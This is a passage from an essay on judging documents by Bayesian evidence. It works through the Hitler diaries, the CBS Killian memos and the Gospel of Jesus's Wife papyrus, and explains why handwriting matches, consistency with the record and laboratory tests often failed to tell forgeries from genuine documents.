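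Kujau's favorite source was the historian Max Domarus's two-volume chronology of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, compiled in 1962. He copied so many official engagements from it that anyone who checked an entry against the published record would probably find that it matched. That match had a Bayes factor close to 1, because a real diary and a fake copied from Domarus would both show it. At the end of each month Kujau added "personal" notes about Hitler's stomach pains and his companion Eva Braun, which were harder to check. After doing the research, he could write a volume in about four and a half hours.

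### What the handwriting experts compared

*Stern* ordered its first tests in April 1982, when it already had more than two dozen volumes. To keep the diaries secret, its staff submitted a single page cut from a volume about Hess's flight to Scotland in 1941. They presented it, along with other documents from Kujau, as newly found Hitler papers.

| Expert and date of verdict | Documents in question | Samples for comparison | Conclusion |
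|---|---|---|---|
| Ordway Hilton, United States, May 11, 1982 | Hess page; telegram to Hungary's ruler, Miklós Horthy | 3 photocopies from the German Federal Archives; 4 originals from Heidemann's collection, all by Kujau | Hitler wrote both |
| Huebner, Rhineland-Palatinate police, May 25, 1982 | Photocopy of the Hess page; 3 other documents | 5 genuine documents from the Federal Archives | Hess page "highly probable"; the others almost certain |
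| Max Frei-Sulzer, Switzerland, June 11, 1982 | Hess page; Horthy telegram | Genuine material from the Federal Archives; Kujau's forgeries from Heidemann's collection | No doubt that Hitler wrote both |

Heidemann apparently did not set out to mislead the experts. When his colleagues asked for samples of Hitler's handwriting, he lent them pieces he believed were genuine, including three signed photographs and a note promoting a general.

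Hilton, who had worked for the New York police for almost thirty years but could not read German, nearly discovered that more than one person had written his known samples. He saw that the cross-stroke of the "A" in "Adolf" slanted downward in the photocopies, which showed Hitler's handwriting, and ran level in the originals, which were in Kujau's. But the originals also carried later dates, and signatures change over the years, so Hilton paid little attention to the difference. He concluded that the same person had written the Hess page and all the known samples.

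All of Huebner's samples were genuine, so contamination can't explain his mistake. Harris points out that Huebner had little material and seems to have hurried. Kujau could also write in Hitler's hand at close to normal speed, which avoided the tremors that often give away slow copying.

### What a match with contaminated samples shows

Suppose an examiner declares a match for 95 in 100 pages by the writer of the samples and for 30 in 100 skilled imitations. If the samples are genuine, a match has a Bayes factor of 0.95 divided by 0.3, or about 3.2. Now suppose the samples also include Kujau's forgeries, and the examiner attributes the differences in handwriting to one man's writing changing over time, as Hilton did. A page by Hitler still matches 95 times in 100 because it resembles the genuine samples, but a page by Kujau now matches just as often because it resembles the forged ones, so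 the Bayes factor falls to 1. The match is good evidence that the page and some of the samples have the same author, but it doesn't help show whether that author was Hitler.

An examiner who thinks contamination is unlikely may still trust the match too much, because the relevant risk is the probability that the samples are contaminated if the page is forged. This probability is high when the page and some of the samples come through the same reporter, because whoever forged the page probably forged those samples too. If it is 90%, the probability that a forged page will match is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.885, and the Bayes factor is only 0.95 / 0.885, or about 1.07. An automated fact-checker faces the same risk if whoever invented a claim also wrote some of the documents it retrieves.

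Hilton's and Frei-Sulzer's reports added almost nothing to Huebner's, because the two men would probably have found a match whether Hitler or Kujau had written the pages. *Stern* nevertheless treated the three reports as three confirmations.

### A crashed plane and sixty volumes

The story of where the diaries had been since 1945 began with a real plane crash. On April 21, 1945, a plane carrying trunks from Hitler's Berlin bunker crashed near the village of Börnersdorf, close to the Czech border. Hitler's pilot, Hans Baur, recalled Hitler being very upset and saying that the plane had carried private archives he intended as "a testament to posterity".

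Baur's memoirs had made the outline of this story public in 1955. Kujau adopted it in the autumn of 1979, more than a year after he gave Stiefel the first diary. Heidemann then researched the crash himself and found the site and the crew's graves. The graves confirmed that a plane had crashed, but not that it had carried diaries or that anyone had rescued them. A forger who had heard about the crash could tell the story as easily as someone who had the papers. When Jäckel confronted Kujau about the fake poem in February 1981, Kujau defended his documents by saying that Heidemann had seen the graves.

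The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, author of *The Last Days of Hitler*, inspected the diaries in a Zurich bank on April 8, 1983, for Times Newspapers. On the plane he had read a summary of the Hess volume and thought it was rubbish. It said Hitler knew of Hess's flight in advance, though Hitler's minister Albert Speer had told Trevor-Roper how Hitler cried out on hearing the news. But at the bank he found 58 volumes, along with drawings, paintings and a helmet, and was staggered by what he later called "a whole coherent archive covering 35 years". He asked himself who would forge sixty volumes "when six would have served his purpose".

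The bulk of the diaries was much less surprising in a forgery than Trevor-Roper assumed, because the forger was paid by the volume. Kujau had bought 22 blank notebooks for 77 marks in all, and *Stern* was paying up to 200,000 marks for each one he filled, even if Heidemann kept part of the money. The diaries' coherence was not good evidence of authenticity either, since one man had made the diaries, the pictures and the certificates that supported them.

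Sixty volumes also gave Kujau many chances to make mistakes, but only a careful reader would have found them. Trevor-Roper did not read German easily and could not decipher the old script, so he relied on *Stern*'s staff to translate. They told him, falsely, that chemical tests had dated the paper to the right period and that they knew who the supplier was. He had Jäckel's telephone number with him, but after signing a pledge of secrecy he decided not to call. He told *The Times* that he thought the diaries were genuine, but he began to express doubts before the end of the month.

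The American historian Gerhard Weinberg, who examined the diaries for *Newsweek* four days after Trevor-Roper, had a better test. He brought a copy of an unpublished diary by Hitler's valet covering the second half of 1943, which a forger was unlikely to have used. But Kujau's entries for the last three months of that year were too sketchy to compare. Weinberg then read an entry in which Hitler grudgingly admired the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, and remarked, "This accords with my own theories." He left inclined to think the diaries were authentic.

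### How the forgery came apart

In 1981 Heidemann read Wilhelm Mohnke three diary entries about Hitler's visits to an SS regiment. Mohnke, a former SS general who had served in the regiment, told him that it had not yet occupied the barracks mentioned in the entries and that the name used for it in the diary came into use only later. Heidemann suggested that Hitler had perhaps written down what he planned to do.

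The Federal Archives received three volumes after *Stern*'s press conference on April 25, 1983. In *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, Henke recounts how he and a colleague, Klaus Oldenhage, examined them separately. They were surprised that the writer had never corrected a word and seemed to know only what newspapers of the time had printed. They also checked the entries against government records. On January 9, 1934, for example, the diarist urges President Hindenburg not to spare Marinus van der Lubbe, the man condemned for burning the German parliament. The records showed that Hindenburg had rejected the plea for mercy three days earlier.

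Some officials at the Interior Ministry still wanted more proof, so the archivists asked for four more volumes. They found that the writer had chosen largely the same events as Domarus, often quoted him directly and repeated many of the mistakes in his book and in the Nazi Party newspaper. Correct dates shared with Domarus were no evidence either way. A mistake that Domarus first made in 1962 could be very strong evidence of forgery, because someone copying from his book would be likely to reproduce it, while Hitler could have made the same mistake only by coincidence. Mistakes from the newspaper were less telling, since Hitler might have read and repeated them.

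The best-known example is an entry about a 1937 telegram in which General Ritter von Epp congratulates Hitler on fifty years in the army. Hitler, who was 48 at the time, had actually congratulated von Epp. Harris reports that Domarus had reversed the two names and Kujau copied the mistake, but Henke writes that Domarus had them in the right order and Kujau misread him.

Handwriting analysis also succeeded once an expert had genuine samples and enough text. Kenneth Rendell, an American specialist, had collected about a hundred examples of Hitler's real handwriting. In New York on May 4 and 5, he cut the capital letters out of a photocopy of the 1932 volume and laid them beside genuine ones. The "E", "H" and "K" were plainly different. Gerd Schulte-Hillen, the managing director of *Stern*'s parent company, was not alarmed by the news, because Rendell had spent only a few hours on the diaries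 and the three earlier experts had taken weeks.

Tests of the materials proved that the diaries were forged. On March 28, almost a month before *Stern* announced the diaries, a federal police expert had warned Heidemann that at least one of the documents submitted in 1982 might contain a paper whitener unknown in Hitler's lifetime. Heidemann called Kujau, who assured him that the whitener had been in use since 1915. Heidemann and Thomas Walde, the head of *Stern*'s history department, ordered further tests but did not tell the editors about the warning. Those tests did not show that the paper was too recent.

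By May 6, federal laboratories in Wiesbaden and Berlin had examined whole volumes, and Harris gives their main findings:

- The paper contained a whitener that did not exist before 1955.
- The binding of the Hess volume, dated 1941, contained a polyester first made in 1953.
- The evaporation of chloride from the ink showed that someone had written the Hess volume within the past two years and the 1943 volume within the past year.
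- The typewriter used for the labels was a model from the right period, but the type showed no wear between labels supposedly made seven years apart.

The government announced the result that day, and *Stern* and the *Sunday Times* called off their serialization, according to *'Hitler diaries' proved to be forged* (2016), The Guardian's reprint of its original report.

These laboratory tests were content checks. A notebook made in the 1930s cannot contain a whitener from 1955, so finding it reduced the odds of authenticity practically to zero. The tests worked because Kujau had not controlled the chemistry of his materials. He had imitated what his customers looked at, and guessed correctly that private collectors would never send their purchases to a laboratory. If he had found blank notebooks from the 1930s, the whitener test would not have exposed the forgery.

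Frei-Sulzer had advised *Stern* in 1982 not to bother testing the paper, because modern techniques could make paper look any age. He was right that passing a test would have proved little, but the paper could still have failed, which would have proved forgery. Harris believes that a competent forensic chemist would have found the postwar chemicals in the Hess page within five hours.

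## The Killian memos, 2004: consistency with the record against chain of custody

On September 8, 2004, during a presidential campaign, CBS News's *60 Minutes Wednesday* broadcast a segment on George W. Bush's service as a pilot in the Texas Air National Guard in the early 1970s. The segment, which Dan Rather presented and Mary Mapes produced, relied partly on memos attributed to Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian, Bush's commanding officer, who had died in 1984. CBS had only copies of the memos, so no laboratory could have dated the paper. In the memos, Killian orders Bush to take the medical examination required of pilots, suspends him from flying, and complains of pressure to give him a good evaluation.

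Other reporters had already written that Bush missed the examination and moved to Alabama. The memos added Killian's private view of these events, apparently in his own words. Critics soon pointed out that the type looked like it came from a modern word processor, but CBS defended the memos for almost two weeks before Rather apologized. Moonves (2005) recounts in *Statement from Leslie Moonves* that the network then asked an independent panel to find out what had gone wrong. Its members were Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, and Louis Boccardi, a former head of the Associated Press.

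In their *Report of the Independent Review Panel* (2005), Thornburgh and Boccardi severely criticized how CBS handled the memos but reached no conclusion on whether they were authentic. CBS dismissed Mapes and asked three executives to resign, according to PBS News Hour's *CBS Ousts Four Executives Over Disputed 60 Minutes Report* (2005). James Goodale, a former general counsel of The New York Times, argued in *The Flawed Report on Dan Rather* (2005) that the panel had all but ignored Mapes's main reason for believing the memos, which was that they agreed with Bush's official records.

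### What Burkett and the examiners told CBS

CBS got the memos from Bill Burkett, a retired lieutenant colonel in the Texas National Guard and a critic of Bush. Before the broadcast, Burkett told CBS that he had received them from George Conn, a former colleague in the Guard. Afterward he admitted he had lied and said a woman named Lucy Ramirez had supplied them. He also said he had copied the papers and burned the ones he was given. Nobody at CBS or on the panel found Ramirez.

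Burkett had an interest in the election too. He wanted to advise the campaign of John Kerry, Bush's opponent, on how to answer a veterans' group that was attacking Kerry's war record. Mapes called the campaign for him while she was still waiting for some of the memos. In Goodale's words, she "traded access to the campaign for access to the documents", but he did not think this reprehensible. The panel called it a clear conflict of interest. As a source with a stake in the outcome, Burkett resembles Laplace's witness who has money on ticket 79. If he, or whoever supplied him, passed on something false, it would very likely be something that damaged Bush.

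In an appendix, *Background on Document Authentication*, the panel describes several ways to establish that a document is authentic. The most common is to ask someone with personal knowledge of its creation, such as the author or a secretary who typed it. Another is to find people who can establish a chain of custody. People usually turn to forensic examiners when neither kind of witness is available. Killian was dead, and before the broadcast CBS had no information from anyone else who knew how the memos were created. It had no chain of custody either, so authentication depended heavily on its four examiners.

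James Pierce concluded the signatures were authentic and saw no reason to doubt the documents. Marcel Matley, the only examiner in the segment, also thought the signatures were genuine, but gave no opinion on the rest. Emily Will did not think the signatures matched. Linda James said she could not authenticate the memos without the originals. Goodale considers Pierce the principal expert and complains that the panel never interviewed him. Thornburgh and Boccardi replied that Pierce had refused an interview, though he did speak to one of their lawyers.

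Even if Pierce and Matley were right about the signatures, they had shown little about the text above them. As the panel explains in its appendix, a copy can hide alterations to the original, and someone could have taken a signature from a real document and added it to a new memo. Real signatures were easy to get, since the White House had released an official evaluation of Bush with Killian's signature in February 2004 (National Review, 2004). A match is about as likely with such a forgery as with a real memo, so its Bayes factor is close to 1. Nobody has proved that the Killian memos were made this way, but the examiners could not rule it out.

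The panel recommends a stricter procedure, in which an editor hires four or five examiners from different schools of thought, includes a type specialist if type is at issue, and keeps each examiner from knowing what the others are doing. The editor then compares their conclusions. If the examiners still disagree after discussing their differences, the editor should not describe the document as authentic. CBS's examiners would have failed this test. Three of them also belonged to the same professional association, which accepts training in graphology, the attempt to read personality from handwriting. A rival body rejects such training, and the panel found that the two camps rarely recommend each other's members.

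This procedure would reject many authentic documents, particularly photocopies. Will told the panel that examiners very rarely declare any document authentic, and that an unqualified opinion based on copies would be even rarer. Suppose each of four examiners would approve 80% of authentic memos and 30% of forged ones, and that their mistakes are independent. All four would approve less than 1% of the forgeries, but only 41% of the authentic memos. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however, if they all study the same signature.

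Will and James both told the panel that the expert on typewriter type was Peter Tytell, an examiner from the rival camp. Tytell concluded in his analysis for the panel that the memos were in Times New Roman, that a typewriter of the early 1970s could not have produced them, and that they were therefore not authentic. Thornburgh and Boccardi found his reasoning sound but declined to decide whether he was right in every respect. His analysis is the strongest evidence of forgery in the case. It is based on the memos themselves, and a forger who owned an old typewriter could have avoided leaving that evidence.

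### How Mapes fitted the memos into the record

Mapes called her method "meshing". She had first become interested in Bush's service in 1999, and obtained official records through Freedom of Information Act requests that year and the next. She used eight of these records to draw up a chronology of what Bush and the Guard had done. She then checked whether the events in each of the six Killian memos she had received fitted the chronology for its date. She concluded that they "fit like a glove", and later set out the comparison for the panel in a 40-page statement.

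In the order to take a medical examination, for example, the dates matched those of Bush's earlier examinations, and the addresses and citations of Air Force regulations were correct. Mapes also had Matley's opinion that Killian had signed it, and Major General Bobby Hodges, once Killian's superior, had confirmed the contents to her before the broadcast. Of this evidence, only Hodges's confirmation drew on private knowledge, since a forger could look up the dates, addresses and regulations and copy the signature.

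CBS also broadcast the opinion of Robert Strong, who had worked in the administration of the Texas Air National Guard. He told Rather that the memos were "compatible with the man that I remember Jerry Killian being". Strong had no knowledge of the documents, so he could say only that they matched what he expected of Killian. This is slightly stronger evidence than agreement with a public file, because a stranger could not look up Killian's character. But most short memos from an annoyed commander would probably have seemed compatible with the man Strong remembered. Anyone who had served with Killian, or had heard such people talk about him, could also have imitated him.

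### The panel's comparison, memo by memo

Thornburgh and Boccardi devoted 17 pages to meshing. They agreed with Mapes about three of the six memos and disagreed, to different degrees, about the rest. The table sets their judgments on content beside what was available to anyone who looked for Bush's records. (Goodale does not identify the memo that the panel thought "may not mesh", but by elimination it appears to be the suspension.)

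| Memo | The panel's judgment | Related material in the official records |
|---|---|---|
| Order to take a medical examination, 1972 | "does not mesh well" | Dates of Bush's earlier examinations |
| Conversation in which Killian reminds Bush of the Guard's investment in him, 1972 | Fits well | Bush's departure for Alabama in May 1972 |
| Suspension from flying, 1972 | "may not mesh" | The official suspension order |
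| Two memos on Killian's refusal to rate Bush, 1973 | Both fit well | An evaluation marked "Not Observed", with Killian's agreement |
| A memo that Mapes did not use | Did not mesh "at all" | None that supports it |

The panel objected to the order because three officers who served in the Guard at the time said that commanders did not customarily "order" anyone to take the examination. Goodale answers that Killian may have done so anyway, and that the officers may not have known every custom. He is right that their statements do not disprove the memo, but they make it somewhat less likely to be authentic, because an unusual order is more likely to come from someone who didn't know the custom than from a commander who did.

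Even the memos that fitted the record well had problems. In one of the two about the evaluation, Killian complains that Colonel Walter Staudt is pushing to "sugar coat" it, but Staudt had left the Guard about a year and a half before the date on the memo. A defender can reply that Staudt may still have had influence after he retired. But if he had still been serving, his name would have counted as a match. A verifier who accepts matches as support and explains away mismatches will find nearly any memo consistent with the record.

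In their reply to Goodale in The New York Review of Books, Thornburgh and Boccardi wrote that their panel had found "numerous inconsistencies in content and format" between the memos CBS aired and Bush's official records. Differences in format are weaker evidence when the disputed document is a private note, since an officer might follow the rules on official forms and ignore them in his own files. They matter more for an order, which Killian would have addressed to Bush and presumably typed in the usual way. A good comparison would have required other private memos by Killian, but the official file contained official papers.

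Mapes also made the weaker claim that there was "nothing in the official Bush records that would rule out the authenticity" of the memos. Goodale believes even the panel had to concede this. But the panel rejected it as a standard, citing CBS's own rule that its staff must be satisfied that a document "is what it purports to be".

The panel was right about this. Eight records cover only a small part of what a squadron commander did and thought over two years, and a forger can put almost anything in the gaps. Suppose the records contradict nothing in 95% of authentic memos and nothing in 80% of forgeries by someone moderately careful. Finding no contradiction then has a Bayes factor of about 1.2, which would raise a 20% probability that a memo is authentic to only about 23%.

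### Who could have known the records?

"Fit like a glove" is a stronger claim, but its value as evidence depends on whether a forger would have read the records. Suppose that authentic memos and forgeries by someone who has read the records both match them closely nine times in ten, while other forgeries do so one time in ten. If a verifier thinks it 80% likely that a forger would have read the records, a close match gives a Bayes factor of about 1.2 in favor of authenticity. At 50%, the factor is still only 1.8.

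The records were not hard to find. Mapes had them by 2000, as did a few other journalists and investigators. According to *Dan Rather, or George W. Bush?*, a post on the political blog Daily Kos, someone in Iowa put the released documents, including the order suspending Bush from flying, on a website in September 2000. The White House released a thick stack of his Guard papers in February 2004, seven months before the broadcast. They included the evaluation that National Review describes, in which Lieutenant Colonel William Harris writes that Bush "has not been observed at this unit" and marks the performance boxes accordingly. Killian adds below that he concurs.

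Anyone who read that page would have known that Killian had not rated Bush, that Harris was the officer responsible and that Bush had left for Alabama in the middle of May 1972. These facts are enough to write at least two of the three memos that the panel thought fitted well. Someone with a grudge against Bush would have had good reason to read the page, but so would an honest person trying to understand genuine memos, so the match with the record does not help to tell forged memos from genuine ones.

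The memos' consistency with the record would have been much better evidence of their authenticity if Mapes had checked them against an unreleased document, as Weinberg tried to do with the unpublished diary of Hitler's valet. Mapes could not use her chronology for this kind of test because she built it from records that others could also get.

### "Correct" but "not real"

The best living witness to Killian's paperwork was his secretary, Marian Carr Knox. She told The Dallas Morning News that the memos were "correct" but "not real", according to the media-watch group FAIR (2004). Goodale defends the broadcast by citing Knox's statement that she had no doubt the information in the memos was correct, but does not mention her view that the memos were not real.

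The two are compatible, as they were for the medieval landowners who forged replacements for lost charters. Someone might have known what Killian thought and written it down for him, or might have tried to reproduce real memos from memory. Knox's evidence therefore makes it more likely that CBS's allegations were true and less likely that Killian wrote the memos. Similarly, Hodges confirmed the facts to Mapes before the broadcast but later told the panel that he did not think the documents were authentic. He still did not dispute the facts.

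Goodale also stresses that nobody has shown the segment's main claims to be untrue. Thornburgh and Boccardi respond that the claims he lists, such as the missed examination and the move to Alabama, were old news. They found no proof that the new information in the memos was substantially true. This is a fair reply to the argument that the broadcast was true anyway, but it does not address Knox and Hodges. Goodale found no reason to disbelieve them and notes that the panel gave none.

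### Goodale and the Pentagon Papers

Goodale's best argument is that few stories based on documents would ever appear if every newspaper insisted on a chain of custody. A prosecutor who introduces seized drugs has to prove who held them from the moment the police took them, but a journalist can almost never prove this for a leaked document. Leakers often have to hide how they got it. The institution that holds the original may be the one accused of wrongdoing, and asking it for help may end the story.

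He gives the example of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, which the Times published in 1971. The paper's staff feared that an antiwar group had forged them. The Defense Department and the Rand Corporation, a research institute, were known to hold the originals, but a call to either would have brought in the FBI. A strict custody rule would have kept one of the most important leaks of the century out of print. Rejecting a surprising truth is one of the two errors a verifier can make, and a panel that studies one failed broadcast has little reason to count it.

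Thornburgh and Boccardi called Goodale's position "astonishing". They wrote that establishing the chain of custody was imperative at CBS because Burkett could not vouch for the memos himself and nobody ever spoke to the person who had supposedly given them to him. CBS had no source like the Times's Daniel Ellsberg.

Goodale replies that the Times did not trust Ellsberg. James Greenfield, the editor in charge of the project, told him that "we thought Ellsberg was a flake". The newspaper's staff instead looked for parts of the Pentagon Papers that had already appeared elsewhere, and found some. They also asked people named in the documents whether they had been where the documents said and had made the statements attributed to them. These checks succeeded, and Goodale maintains that Mapes "followed exactly the same procedures".

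The procedures look alike, but the checks differ in what a forger could have known. An antiwar group could have copied the published passages into a fake, so finding them proved little, as with Mapes's eight records. The interviews were much stronger evidence, because an outsider would not have known what an official had said in a private meeting and would have had to guess. A forger with a one in three chance of guessing each of six such details independently would have about a 1 in 700 chance of getting them all right. Mapes's source, Hodges, confirmed that a commander had been unhappy with a pilot, which a forger could have heard from other officers or guessed.

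Ellsberg's character also matters less than either side claims, because he had worked on the study and at Rand and so was in a position to copy the papers. Burkett had no such access to Killian's private files, and said only that somebody else had given him the memos. The Times had no chain of custody, but it had a plausible account of how its source could have obtained the documents. That account is partial evidence of origin, and it doesn't require a call to the Pentagon.

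If CBS had found an unbroken chain of custody, it would have ruled out the main suspicion, that someone typed the memos in 2004. It would not have settled everything, because, as the panel notes in its appendix, custody gives no certainty about how a document was prepared. If someone had slipped a false memo into Killian's files in 1973, every later custodian could have handled it honestly.

CBS could have made a much smaller check without giving up the story. Burkett had given the network Conn's name, and Goodale himself writes that CBS "clearly should have taken more pains to reach" him. A denial from Conn would have been weak evidence, but a confirmation that he had passed on the memos would have been valuable, and CBS could then have asked where he found them.

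According to CBS News, its president, Andrew Heyward, ordered a review two days after the broadcast, covering the examiners' opinions and the confidential sources behind the story. The panel regarded this as a turning point, but nobody carried out the review at the time, and CBS went on defending the memos.

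## The Gospel of Jesus's Wife, 2012 to 2016: laboratory tests passed and ownership papers forged

On September 18, 2012, at a conference in Rome, Karen King, a historian of Christianity at Harvard, presented a scrap of papyrus the size of a business card. It had 14 incomplete lines in Coptic, an ancient Egyptian language into which early Christians translated many of their texts. One line read "Jesus said to them, My wife", and the next said that she would be able to be his disciple. No other known ancient text described Jesus as married, and King called this one the Gospel of Jesus's Wife. Unlike CBS, which had only copies of the Killian memos and no papers showing who had held them, King had an original that laboratories could test and documents about its previous owner.

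King did not think the papyrus revealed anything about Jesus himself. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Reaction to Karen King's Gospel Discovery* (2012), she believed that someone composed the text in Greek about a century after the Crucifixion and that a scribe copied it into Coptic some two centuries later. If so, it would show only that some early Christians thought Jesus had a wife. The current consensus is that the text is modern, according to Brown's *Gospel of Jesus' Wife* (2017), an entry in a scholarly database of Christian writings outside the Bible.

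### A text that suited its readers

King had spent much of her career studying texts that the early Church left out of the New Testament, especially those that make Mary Magdalene a leading disciple. She thought Mary Magdalene was probably the wife in the fragment. The public knew the idea of a married Jesus from Dan Brown's 2003 novel *The Da Vinci Code*.

This fit made some scholars suspicious. The Harvard classicist Christopher Jones suggested that a forger may have picked King as a "mark" because of her feminist scholarship. Sabar (2016) quotes him in *El increíble cuento de la mujer de Jesucristo*, a Spanish university's repost of Sabar's investigation for The Atlantic. Jones's suggestion is conjecture. The fragment's owner did say he had read King's books and articles before writing to her, but an honest owner looking for an expert would probably have done the same.

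When the owner first e-mailed King in July 2010, she too thought the fragment was "highly likely to be a forgery", and she put the matter aside for most of a year. She then took the papyrus to Roger Bagnall, a leading papyrologist at New York University, and AnneMarie Luijendijk, an authority on Coptic papyri at Princeton. Both concluded that it was authentic. The clumsy penmanship helped convince Bagnall, who said that "a modern scribe wouldn't do that". An anonymous reviewer for the *Harvard Theological Review*, however, took the odd grammar and the look of the ink as signs of forgery.

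The fragment's clumsy Coptic was weak evidence of authenticity. King later argued that a forger good enough to pass scientific tests was very unlikely to write such bad Coptic, but getting old papyrus and making a simple ink takes much less skill than writing an ancient language. A forger who had taken some Coptic classes without doing well in them could easily have used good materials and still made grammatical mistakes.

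### What the laboratories measured

In April 2014 the *Harvard Theological Review* published King's article with the results of several tests. *No Forgery Evidence Seen in "Gospel of Jesus's Wife" Papyrus* (Vergano, 2014) and *Detection of Fakes* (Rabin and Hahn, 2020) describe what the laboratories found. The last column of the table gives the result expected if someone had recently written the text on old papyrus.

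| Test | What it measured | Result | Expected for recent writing on old papyrus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiocarbon dating | Age of the papyrus plant | 659 to 869 | Also an old date |
| Infrared spectroscopy | Chemical makeup of the sheet | Papyrus, possibly old | The same |
| Raman spectroscopy | Pigment in the ink | Soot, as in ancient inks | The same, if the forger used soot |
| Inspection of damaged areas | Whether ink had pooled there | No pooling found | Pooling, unless the forger avoided the damage |

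The first three tests could have exposed a forger who used modern paper or pigment, as similar tests exposed Kujau, but not one who used old papyrus and soot. Blank ancient papyrus is for sale on the antiquities market, and lamp soot is the same substance today as in the eighth century. Raman spectroscopy identifies a pigment by how it scatters light, but Rabin and Hahn write that it cannot date carbon inks.

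These tests have a Bayes factor of 1 against a forger who used both, however precise the instruments. A more exact radiocarbon date would still have dated only the plant. Running more such tests doesn't help either, because factors of 1 multiply to 1. Sabar writes that the fragment had passed more advanced laboratory tests, inch for inch, than almost any other papyrus in history, but a reasonably careful forgery would have passed most of them.

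Passing the laboratory tests was still some evidence of authenticity, because some forgers are careless. Suppose three in four forgers who would approach a Harvard professor use old papyrus and soot ink, and their work passes as often as genuine papyri do, while the other forgers' work always fails. A pass then has a Bayes factor of 1 divided by 0.75, or about 1.3, which would raise a 50% probability of authenticity to 57%.

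The radiocarbon date was also awkward for King. A first test, at a laboratory in Arizona, failed because of contamination. A second, in Massachusetts, dated the papyrus to centuries after the fourth, the century to which Bagnall and Luijendijk had dated the handwriting. King suggested the fragment was a late copy of an earlier text, which is possible. But suppose only 5% of genuine fragments with fourth-century handwriting are this late, compared with 20% of the old scraps a forger might buy. Once the verifier has ruled out modern papyrus, the date then multiplies the odds of forgery by 4.

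Malcolm Choat, an expert on ancient writing, found no "smoking gun" but added that his examination could not prove the fragment genuine. In the same issue, Leo Depuydt of Brown University called it an obvious forgery because of its grammar. King told reporters that "All of the evidence points to it being ancient". Smithsonian magazine's *The "Gospel of Jesus' Wife" Is Most Likely Not a Modern Fake* (2014) went further, claiming in its subheading that chemical analyses showed the text "was written thousands of years ago", although no test had dated the writing.

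Another weakness of the infrared study was that MIT researchers judged the fragment's age by comparing it with a papyrus from the same owner, a copy of the Gospel of John that Vergano calls "verified". Ordway Hilton's comparison in the Hitler diaries case had the same flaw.

### Mistakes copied from modern editions

Scholars began to find the text's sources long before the test results came out. In September 2012 Francis Watson of Durham University showed that almost every word on the fragment also occurs in the Gospel of Thomas, an ancient collection of Jesus's sayings that survives in Coptic. Andrew Bernhard, an independent researcher, proposed that a forger had rearranged short excerpts from Thomas and changed some masculine pronouns to feminine ones, which would have required only basic Coptic.

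King answered that ancient authors also borrowed from one another, as the overlaps between the Gospels of Matthew, Mark and Luke show. This was a fair reply to Watson, but it didn't explain why the fragment shares a typographical error with an edition of Thomas posted online in 2002. A modern typing error in a supposedly ancient text is strong evidence of copying, as Domarus's mistakes were in the Hitler diaries.

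In 2015 Harvard released the transcription and English translation that the owner had sent King. *The Gospel of Jesus's Wife* (Jacobs, 2023) reports that readers traced both the Coptic and the translation to an online version of Thomas. The owner had told King that someone in Germany translated the fragment in the 1980s.

The companion fragment of John provided even better evidence. Two weeks after Harvard announced the test results, the Coptic scholar Christian Askeland recognized its text. Askeland (2014) explains in *A Fake Coptic John And Its Implications* that the fragment is a crude copy of Herbert Thompson's 1924 edition of a much older manuscript. Mark Goodacre's NT Blog (2014) set the two side by side and showed that the forger had copied every second line, which made it look as if the missing words had been on a lost part of the page. A PDF of Thompson's edition, created in 2005,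 was available online.

All 17 line breaks on the fragment match Thompson's, according to Evangelical Textual Criticism (2014), the blog where Askeland published his discovery. If each break independently had an even chance of matching, the chance of all 17 matching would be about 1 in 131,000. The forger departed from the pattern of alternate lines only once, where he had to turn a page of Thompson's 1924 edition, and an ancient scribe could not have been affected by that book's page breaks.

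Radiocarbon testing dated the John fragment's papyrus to the eighth century, but Rabin and Hahn point out that the fragment's dialect of Coptic had died out by then. The date was therefore evidence against the John fragment, although it had looked like support for both fragments.

Askeland (2015), in *A Lycopolitan Forgery of John's Gospel*, argues that the John fragment and the wife fragment share the same handwriting, ink and writing instrument, so the same forger wrote both. A Columbia University team had tested the inks and concluded that they differed, but a forger can mix two batches of ink, so a difference would not rule out a single forger. In June 2014 the Coptic scholar Emmel (2014), in *The Codicology of the New Coptic (Lycopolitan) Gospel of John Fragment*, wrote that any scientific opinion on the wife fragment now had to start from Askeland's discovery.

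A content check had exposed the forgery two years before Sabar published his investigation of the owner. The check worked because the forger copied mechanically from editions that scholars could look up. A forger with better Coptic could have composed new sentences and avoided Thompson's line breaks, leaving scholars much less evidence.

### The owner and his papers

King had promised not to name the owner, but she had disclosed the contents of his papers. The most important was a photocopied contract, dated November 12, 1999, for the purchase of six Coptic papyri from a German named Hans-Ulrich Laukamp. Another was a scan of a photocopied letter to Laukamp, dated 1982, in which the Berlin Egyptologist Peter Munro reported that a colleague had identified one of the papyri as part of the Gospel of John. According to an unsigned, undated note, the same colleague had seen a fragment in which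 Jesus mentions a wife. Laukamp, Munro and the colleague were dead, and King wrote in 2014 that the lack of information about the papyrus's origin was "unfortunate".

These papers, if authentic, would have been a good defense against the textual evidence, because a fragment that Laukamp sold in 1999 could not contain an error copied from a 2002 website. Either the shared error was a coincidence or the account of the sale was false.

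Sabar looked for Laukamp in American public records and found that he had owned a house in Venice, Florida, and part of a German auto-parts company. The company's American branch had listed a third officer, Walter Fritz, who had studied Egyptology at the Free University in Berlin, where Munro taught. On August 26, 2012, more than three weeks before King's announcement, Fritz had registered the web address gospelofjesuswife.com. Only King's inner circle knew the name at the time. Fritz at first denied being the owner but confirmed it after Sabar presented his evidence. (The reporter Owen Jarus of Live Science had already suspected him in 2015, according to Bible History Daily's *Down the Rabbit Hole*.)

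Fritz told Sabar that the sale took place in Laukamp's kitchen in Florida. Laukamp's stepson and the stepson's wife said Laukamp was in Berlin in November 1999, at his dying wife's hospital bed every day. Fritz replied that Laukamp had gone back to Florida, perhaps twice, and that he might have travel records to prove it, but he never sent any. According to the contract, Laukamp had also acquired the papyri in Potsdam, East Germany, in 1963. But Laukamp had escaped from East Germany by swimming across a lake, probably in 1961, so he would have had to slip back in and escape again.

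The Munro letter looked better, and a close colleague of Munro's who examined a photo of it thought the signature and stationery looked "100% authentic". But Sabar noticed that the letter gave Laukamp an address that had never existed, and he collected other letters by Munro from a former student, two academics and the keeper of Munro's archive. The university institute began using the letterhead only around April 1990, and the typeface appeared in Munro's other letters only from the early 1990s. Munro also normally typed the German letter ß, but this letter used "ss" instead. After seeing the other letters, the colleague withdrew his opinion.

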